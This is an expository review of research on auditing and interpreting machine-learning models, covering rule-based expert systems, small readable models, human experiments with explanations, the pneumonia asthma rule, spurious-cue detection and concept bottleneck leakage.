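In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor attribute the difficulty to people usually not specifying each rule's job. In DEC's XCON, one rule might state a fact about hardware while another controlled the order of work, and both had the same if-then form. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) also discuss how rules become coupled and how dividing a rule base into parts makes it easier to change.

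DEC's remedy was RIME, a new rule-based language with a method for organising the rules written in it. RIME divides the job into named subtasks and gives each rule one role within a subtask. Some rules propose next steps, others eliminate or choose among the proposals, and others carry out the chosen step. In RIME, the memory rule in the example would only propose a slot. A separate rule could compare that slot with the alternatives before anything changed, and a maintainer would know where to find the comparison.

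This can help even if the total number of rules stays the same, because a person has fewer rules to consider together. Suppose the 6,200 rules fell into 62 groups of 100 that did not affect one another. That would leave about 307,000 pairs to check, roughly 850 hours' work at ten seconds each. Real groups do affect one another, so the saving would be smaller. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while DEC was still writing it, so their paper covers its potential rather than its record in use.

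These papers are mostly reports of experience, and some recommend a new method, so their writers had reason to emphasize the faults of the old one. But the old method worked well enough that, according to Bobrow and colleagues, XCON configured over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 computers, and its benefits easily justified the high cost of maintenance. Polit reports that DEC's first maintenance group needed about a year and much help from the university to take over the system, and that the company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

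Maintaining a program is also harder than some audits. A maintainer has to predict what a change will do, while an auditor may only need to know whether the system makes a certain mistake. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned history based on papers by XCON's builders, describes this simpler kind of check. In late 1979, six experts examined the program's output for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found errors, the builders changed the rules, and the program ran the orders again. The experts could see the results, so they did not need to predict how the rules would interact, but they learned much less about orders outside the 50.

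### The case for keeping models small

Another solution is to keep the model small. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, people should use models they can read rather than a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow) with a separate explanation attached. That explanation may misrepresent how the black box works, whereas a small rule set needs no separate explanation because people can read the rules themselves.

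Rudin argues that a small model often makes no more mistakes than a large one on tabular data, meaning rows and columns with meaningful entries such as age or income. She reasons that when outcomes are hard to predict, many different models tend to be about equally accurate, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether criminal defendants in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. In tests on the Florida data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula, though both were right only about two-thirds of the time. But anyone can see that the small model treats men aged 18 to 20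 differently from women of the same age, and can argue about whether a court should do so.

To find models of this kind, a learning algorithm can search for the rule list with the lowest value of

error + λ × number of rules,

where error is the share of past cases that the list gets wrong and λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. Suppose a list of five rules gets 12% of past loans wrong and a list of nine gets 11.2% wrong. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.17 and 0.202, so the algorithm chooses five rules. If λ is 0.001, they are 0.125 and 0.121, and it chooses nine. An extra rule has to reduce the error by more than λ to be worth including.

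This penalty affects fairness. If λ is 0.01, a rule that affects only 0.5% of applicants will never be included, even if the model is wrong about all of them without it. The penalty therefore makes a model easier to read partly by leaving out rules for small groups, so an auditor should check those groups separately. It also doesn't measure every kind of difficulty, since it is the same for a rule with one condition as for a rule with five.

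A scoring system is a small additive model with whole-number points. Here is one for the bank, which refuses anyone with four points or more:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| One or two missed payments in the past two years | 2 |
| Three or more missed payments | 4 |
| Repayments above 35% of income, up to 45% | 2 |
| Repayments above 45% of income | 4 |
| Asks for more than £5,000 | 1 |
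| Oldest account under a year old | 1 |

The woman who asked for £12,000 gets two points for her missed payment, two for her repayments and one for the size of the loan. Her total is five, so the bank still refuses her. The points give the same answer as the five original rules for 35 of the 36 kinds of applicant. The exception is someone with no missed payments and low repayments who wants a large loan and has a new account. The rules refuse this person, but the points add up to only two, which is too few for a refusal.

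No other choice of points would remove every disagreement with the rules. To match them, the points for a missed payment and repayments of 38% would together have to reach the cut-off, and so would those for a large loan and a new account. All four would then total at least twice the cut-off. But the points for a missed payment and a large loan must total less than the cut-off, and so must those for repayments of 38% and a new account, so the same four would also have to total less than twice the cut-off, which is impossible. How much the missing interaction matters depends on how many applicants belong to the one kind that the points treat differently from the rules.

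### Measuring a model in visual chunks

Counting rules or points is a crude way to measure how hard a model is to read. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues tried in *COGAM* (2020) to count what a reader sees in a chart. They used generalized additive models, in which each input has its own curve and the model adds up the heights of the curves:

prediction = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Earlier research found that a line graph takes longer to understand the more often it changes direction. Abdul and colleagues therefore treat each stretch between turning points as one visual chunk, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. They can show an input with a straight-line effect as a single bar. Their program, COGAM, looks for accurate models with fewer inputs, more straight lines and smoother curves. It also uses a penalty called λ, which applies to how sharply the curves bend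 rather than to the number of rules.

To measure the load each kind of chunk puts on a reader, they timed 305 people who each studied one of 27 versions of a chart about house prices. They put the load of a straight-line graph at 1.83 times that of one section of a curve, and the load of a bar at 0.686 times. But their fitted equation gives about 1.2 for a bar. They seem to have divided the bar's load by that of a straight line instead of a curve section, which would make models with many bars look easier to read than they are. The equation also explained only about a third of the variation in reading time (on a logarithmic scale), even with people's age and recall included.

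Abdul and colleagues' visual chunks may not be chunks in Cowan's sense either. Each section of a curve added less reading time than a straight-line graph did, and they suggest that people take in several sections as a batch. A reader may see a familiar shape such as a U as one unit, even though they count it as two.

In the main study, 398 participants each studied one of three explanations of a model that predicted Boston house prices from up to 12 inputs. One explanation showed a sparse linear model as bars, another showed the full additive model as curves, and the third was a COGAM mixture of both. Abdul and colleagues chose a mixture that was about as accurate as the full model and about as easy to read as the bars, so the study tested COGAM at its best.

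| Measure | Bars | COGAM | Full curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |
| Reproducing the charts from memory | Better | Better | Worse |
| Working out the effect of a change, with the charts in view | Worst | Middle | Best |

The last row matters most for auditing. A simpler explanation helped when people had to remember it, but when they could look at it again, as an auditor can, they answered most accurately with the most complicated one. Part of the reason may be that people can read the effect of a change off a curve, whereas with a bar they have to do the multiplication themselves. One participant complained of having to do "a large portion of the math".

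The sizes of the study's three groups add up to 381, not 398, and the paper is inconsistent about which explanation people found easiest. The participants were unusually good at reading charts, since about four in five of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey did not pass the screening test. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users could not interpret such explanations well, so an explanation described as readable may be readable only to a minority.

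Their simulations on four datasets partly support Rudin. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, a sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the full set of curves. On two other datasets, some COGAM models matched the accuracy of the curves with about as little to read as the bars. On the fourth, using a simpler chart reduced accuracy. All four datasets had named numerical inputs, and the comparison was with additive models, not large neural networks.

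### Where small models run out

Rudin's case is much weaker when the inputs mean little on their own. A lender can learn something about an applicant from a missed payment, but the brightness of one pixel doesn't show whether a photograph contains a cat. If the cat moves a little to the left, nearly every pixel changes but the right answer stays the same. Rules about pixels would have to cover all these arrangements, and rules about ears and whiskers need something to find them first. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, but they still need a neural network to recognise the parts.

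Language poses a similar problem. The word "fine" can mean a penalty, good weather or grudging consent, depending on the words around it. Open-ended tasks add another difficulty, because the formula above needs a count of errors, and there is no obvious way to count the errors in a letter of condolence. For language, images and open-ended tasks, nobody knows of a small rule model that performs about as well as the best neural networks.

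Researchers can instead train a readable model to imitate an unreadable one, a method called distillation. They run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and fit rules or curves to them. Abdul and colleagues cite earlier work that used additive models to explain black boxes in this way. An auditor then reads the copy. Researchers usually measure its faithfulness by how often it agrees with the original.

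A copy can agree with a network on most decisions and still not reproduce the fault an auditor is looking for. If a copy agrees with the bank's network on 98% of 200,000 decisions, it differs on 4,000. Suppose the network wrongly refuses seasonal workers in one region, who make up 1% of applicants. The copy could treat all of them correctly and still score 98%. A penalty on the number of rules makes this more likely, because a rule that reproduces a rare fault improves agreement very little. The auditor would approve the copy while the bank went on using the faulty network.

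Copying a language model is a far larger task. If a set of rules picked the same next word as the model 95% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, it would reproduce a 100-word answer exactly about 0.6% of the time. Exact agreement is too strict a test, since two answers can mean the same thing in different words, but a looser test needs someone to judge whether they do. Distillation is more promising for a narrow behaviour, such as sorting customer complaints into ten categories, because the auditor can name the categories and count the disagreements. A copy of everything a language model does would probably run into the same difficulties as XCON long before it was complete, since DEC needed 6,200 rules just to configure its own computers.

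## Spotting a model's mistakes from its explanation

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes a hypothetical weather model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling ones on even-numbered days. Anyone could follow it and would score full marks in an experiment like the ones about aliens, which mostly measured how long people took to apply rules. To notice that the model is nonsense, a person has to know something about weather that the model does not contain.

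Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, justifiable if it conflicts with little of what they already know, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. The weather model is comprehensible but not justifiable. An auditor wants to find out whether a model is right, but approving its explanation shows only that the auditor found the explanation plausible.

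Auditing also takes spare attention. A person who is busy adding up weights may never ask whether the case is odd.

### A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants on Mechanical Turk estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression model. The model used either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predicted price.

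The researchers built the models so that their rounded prices matched for all but one of the apartments, so the groups differed only in how the model looked. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, including people whose model used only two of them.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The results for the ten ordinary apartments were:

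| Model | Average error in guessing the model's price | Average gap between own estimate and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

The visible two-input model was by far the easiest to simulate, and the visible eight-input model was harder to simulate than even the hidden ones. But people did not follow the visible two-input model significantly more closely than the hidden eight-input one, although following either would have made their estimates more accurate.

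The last two apartments were chosen to expose the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers expected people who could see the weights to be better at correcting this. Instead, they stayed closer to the model's price than people who could not (p = 0.003). On the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who could see the weights were again less accurate, and people with no model did best. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results.

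In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer did any detectable harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the difference. One was information overload, since people with a lot of detail on the screen may have missed the strange apartments unless they had already studied them. The other was that people in the earlier experiments could see their own guess of the model's price and may have stayed near it. People who understood the model guessed high, while those who could not see the weights guessed lower because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

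The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, which removed the second explanation. It used only the two-input model, and half of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The model overpriced both test apartments, so lower estimates are better:

| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| No message, weights visible | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
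| No message, weights hidden | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Message, weights visible | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Message, weights hidden | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, seeing the weights added about $110,000 to the average estimate for each apartment. With it, the remaining differences were not significant.

This fits the overload account but does not prove it, because nobody recorded what people looked at or how they reasoned. Seeing the arithmetic may instead have made the price look better justified, and the message may have helped by making people doubt the price. The evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-input model were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-input model, but the second experiment found no significant difference.

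Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues stress that they mean an overload of visual attention, not working memory, so this is not Cowan's capacity limit. The participants had no deadline and understood the inputs, such as the number of bathrooms. Their failure is closest to a gap in coverage within a single screen, since they left part of the case unexamined. The remedy was easy to apply, and the researchers suggest that a second model could flag unusual inputs automatically, though such a warning would not help with a fault that affects ordinary cases.

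The participants were also members of the public, and nobody had asked them to audit the model. The researchers built the test around a flaw they had found by inspecting the model themselves, which was that it put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms. Many participants were shown the same $350,000 figure, but they were trying to price an apartment, not find fault with the model.

### The asthma rule

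*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which doctors and computer scientists found a fault by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, they were trying to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of rating a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

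Another model in the project learned rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

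The error was easy to see because the rule was about asthma, a familiar condition, stood on a line of its own, and contradicted what readers already believed. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to question the rule. Explaining it did take doctors, who were present at the project's meetings.

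Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had received the same care. In slides for a 2022 talk, Caruana notes that a model with such patterns is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer needs to predict what will happen to patients under normal care, while a doctor deciding on admission needs to know what would happen without it. An auditor therefore has to know the model's intended use as well as the patterns it has learned.

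The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. The network might have learned, for instance, that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

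Such patterns can go unnoticed for years even in readable models. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 56 terms, some for pairs of inputs, to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The asthma rule is one memorable success, and nobody knows how many other faults readers missed.

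The same method produced a far larger model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine so many terms carefully, so they sort the terms for each patient by how much they raise the predicted risk, and show the top six for three patients. This works well for explaining why a patient's predicted risk is high. But a term like the one for asthma lowers the predicted risk, so it would be near the bottom of the list, and a reader who stopped after six would miss it.

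### Explanations that sound right

People noticed the asthma rule because it surprised them. They are more likely to miss a fault that fits their expectations. Suppose the pneumonia model had exaggerated the danger of cancer threefold. Doctors would expect cancer to raise the risk, so they would probably approve the term unless they checked its size against other data.

Fürnkranz and colleagues studied what makes a rule convincing when people cannot check it. They collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 crowdworkers on rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. They chose these subjects because people could understand the rules but not reliably judge whether they were true. In the first experiment, participants saw a short rule and a longer one that applied to a similar number of cases, and said which was more plausible. One pair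 consisted of a rule with a single condition about a mushroom's smell and a rule with four conditions about its gills, stalk, ring and spores.

The table gives the correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means people preferred longer rules.

| Subject | Judgements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
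| Quality of life | 184 | 0.20 |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |

People did not prefer short rules in any of the four subjects, and in two they tended to prefer longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which 85% of people thought a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The parallel is loose, because an extra condition in a rule narrows the cases it applies to and may make it more accurate, so preferring a longer rule is not always a mistake. Here the longer rules were mostly no more accurate than the short ones, so length was a poor reason to prefer them.

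Some participants may also have read "and" in a rule as adding two groups together, as it does in "he invited friends and colleagues", when it actually keeps only the cases that belong to both. When the researchers screened out people who misunderstood this, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28. The screening removed 31% of people in one topic and 44% in the other, compared with 11% and 13% before, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways.

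In a further experiment, people rating rules about films were also shown how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They preferred rules with higher success rates, but the number of films had no detectable effect on their preferences. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a competing rule for 29 of 55 (53%). The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the larger group and 13 for the smaller, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the second rule is better. An auditor who made the same mistake might approve a lending rule based on only a few dozen borrowers.

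A further risk is that an explanation of a neural network may be plausible but unfaithful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people predict how a language model would answer a follow-up question, before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations helped most when they gave a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. But some were persuasive but uninformative, and led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

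People also supply their own explanations. In the user study for *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw which words had led a model to classify a review as fake. When they tried to work out why those words mattered, some invented reasons that had nothing to do with the model. Descriptions of broader language patterns, proposed by another language model, helped them compare the classifier's reasoning with their own, but they tended to accept the descriptions that matched their own rules of thumb.

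Asking people which explanation they like does not solve this problem. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations written as sentences well above highlighted words on all six qualities surveyed, including satisfaction and understandability. These ratings do not measure whether anyone found an error.

Giving people something to check the explanation against may be more useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowdworkers checked facts with an AI system. They overwhelmingly named the source documents as the most useful information, whether the system's advice was right or wrong. Those who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less were more likely to use the documents.

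### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

An auditor often does not know what fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, it relies on a tag that a hospital has printed on some of the images. The tag is a spurious cue because it predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has no real connection with the disease.

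To test whether explanations would help her, the researchers added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They then put the cue on new images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

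The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. Concept scores measure how strongly the output depends on a concept the user chose, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced the output.

In the human part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, judged models that classified dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. The median ratings were:

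| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. Heat maps and concept scores lowered its rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the normal model at 4, so they helped somewhat, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from using the model. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected it. Concept scores require someone to name the suspect concept in advance, and an auditor can't do that when the fault is unknown.

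Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer. When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, heat maps usually highlighted the tag. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a bright patch there is weak evidence of a fault. Heat maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, and concept scores missed it even when the researchers tested for blur directly.

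A heat map can highlight the tag only in images that contain it. If 1% of X-rays carry the tag and the engineer inspects 50 at random, she has only about a 40% chance of seeing even one. The readers of the asthma rule did not have this problem, because a list of rules includes asthma whether or not the next patient has it.

Heat maps of untagged images may still contain traces of the fault. For three of the four heat-map methods, the maps from normal and spurious models had similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.42, where 1 means identical, which is fairly weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unknown cues, and judges them by how much they differ between models with and without the cue. A measurable difference is a reason not to dismiss these methods altogether. But the engineer has only one model, and would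 need a sound version to compare it with or some other way to tell which differences mattered.

False alarms also occur when a language model reports on itself. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers put hints in some questions and told the models to report any hints. The models reported every hint, but they also reported hints in 150 of the 220 trials that had none. At these rates, if half of an auditor's questions contained hints, a model's report of a hint would be correct only about 59% of the time.

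Testers can still use an explanation to decide what to test. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attributions, the text equivalent of heat maps, to choose which parts of an input to change. If a change should leave the correct answer the same but the model's answer changes, the tester has found a failure. Many of the failures in the study came from heavy reliance on names and topical keywords. With this method, a false alarm wastes a test, but testers may never test a cue that the attributions don't highlight.

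## Explaining a neural network with a list of named concepts

Adebayo and colleagues' concept scores test one suspected cue at a time. Researchers can also use a long list of everyday concepts, such as "bed" and "sofa", to describe a network's answers. They can fit the concepts to a finished network, or train a new network that must base its predictions on them.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, fitted concepts to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Their explanation of the answer "bedroom" is a sum over 37 concepts. A bed in the photograph adds 4.2 points, a coffee table takes away 1.5, sky adds 1.3, a sofa takes away 1.3, and the list goes on down to a flower, which takes away 0.1. Suppose a photograph shows a bed, a windowpane, a chair, a cushion and a curtain. Its total is

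4.2 + 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 4.3.

Each kind of scene has its own list, and the explanation predicts that the network will choose the scene with the highest total.

Researchers choose the points using a probe dataset, a collection of photographs in which people have already marked the concepts. They run the network on these photographs, record its answers, and find the points that best reproduce them, with a penalty that favours shorter lists. The resulting list is a copy of the network, like the rules and curves obtained by distillation, and can miss the same kinds of fault. It also shows only which concepts tend to accompany an answer, so nobody can tell from it why sky should count towards a bedroom.

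### How many concepts can people use?

Because the points add up, a reader can consider one concept at a time. To find out how well people manage this, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk. Some saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones that were present. As they ticked, a program added up the points for four possible scenes. They then said which scene they thought the network had chosen. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs that the network had assigned to a scene.

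| Explanation | People | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that people ticked | Accuracy in predicting the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Examples only | 25 | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. People took longer with the concept lists than with the examples and scored only slightly higher. Individual scores varied so widely that this difference may be due to chance.

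For the three concept groups, the last column shows how accurate people would have been if they had always chosen the scene with the highest total, regardless of what they actually guessed. The researchers also used only photographs for which ticking the right boxes would give the network's answer. All the errors in those groups therefore came from ticking the wrong boxes. With a real explanation, there would also be errors when people ticked the right ones.

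People overlooked more concepts on longer lists but predicted the network about as well. A likely reason is that most concepts carry few points. In the bedroom example, overlooking the curtain changes the total from 4.3 to 4.6, while overlooking the bed changes it to 0.1. The absolute values of the last fourteen of the 37 concepts add up to 3.3 points, less than the bed alone. An auditor still has to check the small items, since one of them may be the fault.

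### Is 32 the limit?

Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper bound of 32 concepts from this study, and consider longer explanations much less useful in practice. The main evidence for this limit is participants' stated preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network, and chose the one they liked best. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, with 16 the most popular, and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that a developer looking for a bug might tolerate a longer list.

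The results of the ticking task give no particular reason to set the limit at 32 concepts. People's accuracy in predicting the network's output was only about one percentage point lower with 32 concepts than with 8, and nobody tried the task with 64. The share of concepts they recognised fell much more, by nearly 11 percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts and about 4 between 16 and 32. A limit based on that decline would be closer to 8.

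Later papers nevertheless treat the number as settled. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites the earlier study for the claim that people can realistically reason with only a few concepts, typically 16 or 32, and uses 16 in its main experiments. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) cites the same study to argue that people cannot process dozens of concepts at once, and also cites Miller and Cowan on how few items people can consider together.

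The people ticking boxes had the list in front of them and a program to do the sums, so their limit was a different one, apparently time. They spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept with the shortest list and 1.4 with the longest, so they may have missed more because they hurried. The researchers gave each person in the 32-concept group five photographs instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

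Existing methods draw on far more than 32 concepts. An early concept-based classifier of birds used 112, one method for explaining scenes used 660, and two methods for labelling parts of networks used 1,197. At 1.4 seconds each, checking 1,197 concepts against one photograph would take nearly half an hour. The comparison with 32 is a little unfair, though, because a method may use its concepts as a dictionary and apply only one to each part of the network. The length of the explanation is what matters to the reader, and it can be much shorter than the dictionary.

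A program can also shorten the list. Barker and colleagues trained a model to recognise birds from any subset of 28 concepts, such as wing colour and belly colour. Their program starts with no concepts and repeatedly adds the one that makes the model most certain of its answer, so it tends to skip belly colour if wing colour already provides similar information. The model reached its best accuracy with six concepts. They also collected 900 selections from people, which varied a great deal and favoured concepts that were less informative for identifying the species.

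The six concepts are faithful in one respect, since the model makes its prediction without the other 22. But the program chooses a new set for each photograph, so an auditor who wants to know how the model treats birds in general still has to consider all 28.

### Another set of photographs, another explanation

A short list can be easy to read and still depend heavily on how researchers made it. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same method to explain a scene-classification network twice, once with the probe dataset ADE20k and once with Pascal. For a hockey arena, the leading concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

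They then used each dataset to label 123 neurons, the individual units of the network. The two labels differed greatly for about half of the neurons (the paper reports 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix). One neuron got the label "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Much of the difference between the explanations probably comes from what the datasets contain. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and "dog" was among the leading concepts for a corn field only with Pascal. An auditor who used only Pascal might have investigated why dogs mattered to the model's recognition of corn fields.

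Adding more concepts would not fully solve the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network on each dataset to reproduce the original network's answers. This layer could use all the information in the network's internal activity, including information no one had named, but it matched the original on only 75.7% of ADE20k photographs and 63.7% of Pascal ones. They treat these figures as upper limits for any explanation fitted on the same photographs. The shortfall arises because a probe dataset does not show enough of what the network does.

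Some of the concepts are also doubtful explanations. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder for a network to learn than "bathroom" itself. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than it recognises toilets, it probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first finding a toilet.

### Building the concepts into the network

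Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. The first stage of the network scores each named concept from the input, and the second stage makes the prediction from those scores, so nobody has to guess which concepts a finished network uses. If the first stage wrongly scores a bird as having blue wings, a person can correct the score and see whether the prediction changes.

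The scores can carry information that the concept names don't describe, a fault called leakage. Suppose the bank trains a bottleneck whose only concept is "has missed a payment". Among applicants who have missed one, the first stage gives 0.97 to people from one neighbourhood and 0.93 to everyone else. Both scores round to 1, so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But if the second stage multiplies the score by −10 and refuses anyone below −9.5, it refuses the first group, at −9.7, and accepts the second, at −9.3. The bank is then choosing among these applicants by neighbourhood, even though the only concept on its list is about payments.

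*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes leakage as difficult to detect because it does not make the model's predictions worse. One test keeps only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task and measures how well their scores predict the answer. Another trains two simple classifiers, one on the true concept labels and one on the network's scores for the same concepts. If the scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

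An obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this version, known as a hard bottleneck, as an ad hoc fix. Rounding would stop the bank's model from using the difference between 0.97 and 0.93, but it also discards legitimate information, such as how confident the first stage was.

A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts contained than the true concepts did, using one training run of each of four designs. The original bottleneck design scored 0.052 and the leakiest design 0.108. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the information did not need to leak through them.

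Many designs add such a route deliberately. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy because the list leaves out something the task needs. Researchers therefore add an unnamed channel for the missing information, and may train it to contain as little as possible about the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts these bypasses as a form of leakage.

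A bypass also makes corrections less reliable. If a person changes "blue wings" to "brown wings" but the unnamed channel still contains evidence of blue wings, the model's answer may not change. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a design in which correcting a named concept also adjusts the parts of the unnamed channel that usually vary with it. This should make corrections more effective, but the channel's contents remain unnamed.

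### Language models built on named concepts

A language model can handle either stage of a bottleneck. *Chat-CBM* (2025) uses one for the second stage of an image classifier. When a dataset has no concept labels, the first stage picks the ten concepts that best match the picture and passes their names to the language model, which chooses the answer. Ten names are easy to read, and small differences between scores should have less influence on the answer. But the language model, itself a black box, replaces the weighted sum in working out what those concepts imply.

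Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead built 33,732 named concepts into a language model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. They found existing concept lists unsuitable because the lists consisted of single words, covered too few subjects, or might not mean anything to people. So they had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags, and had a language model name the groups. Nearly all the concepts are topics, and the rest cover tone, references to demographic groups and a few matters relevant to AI safety.

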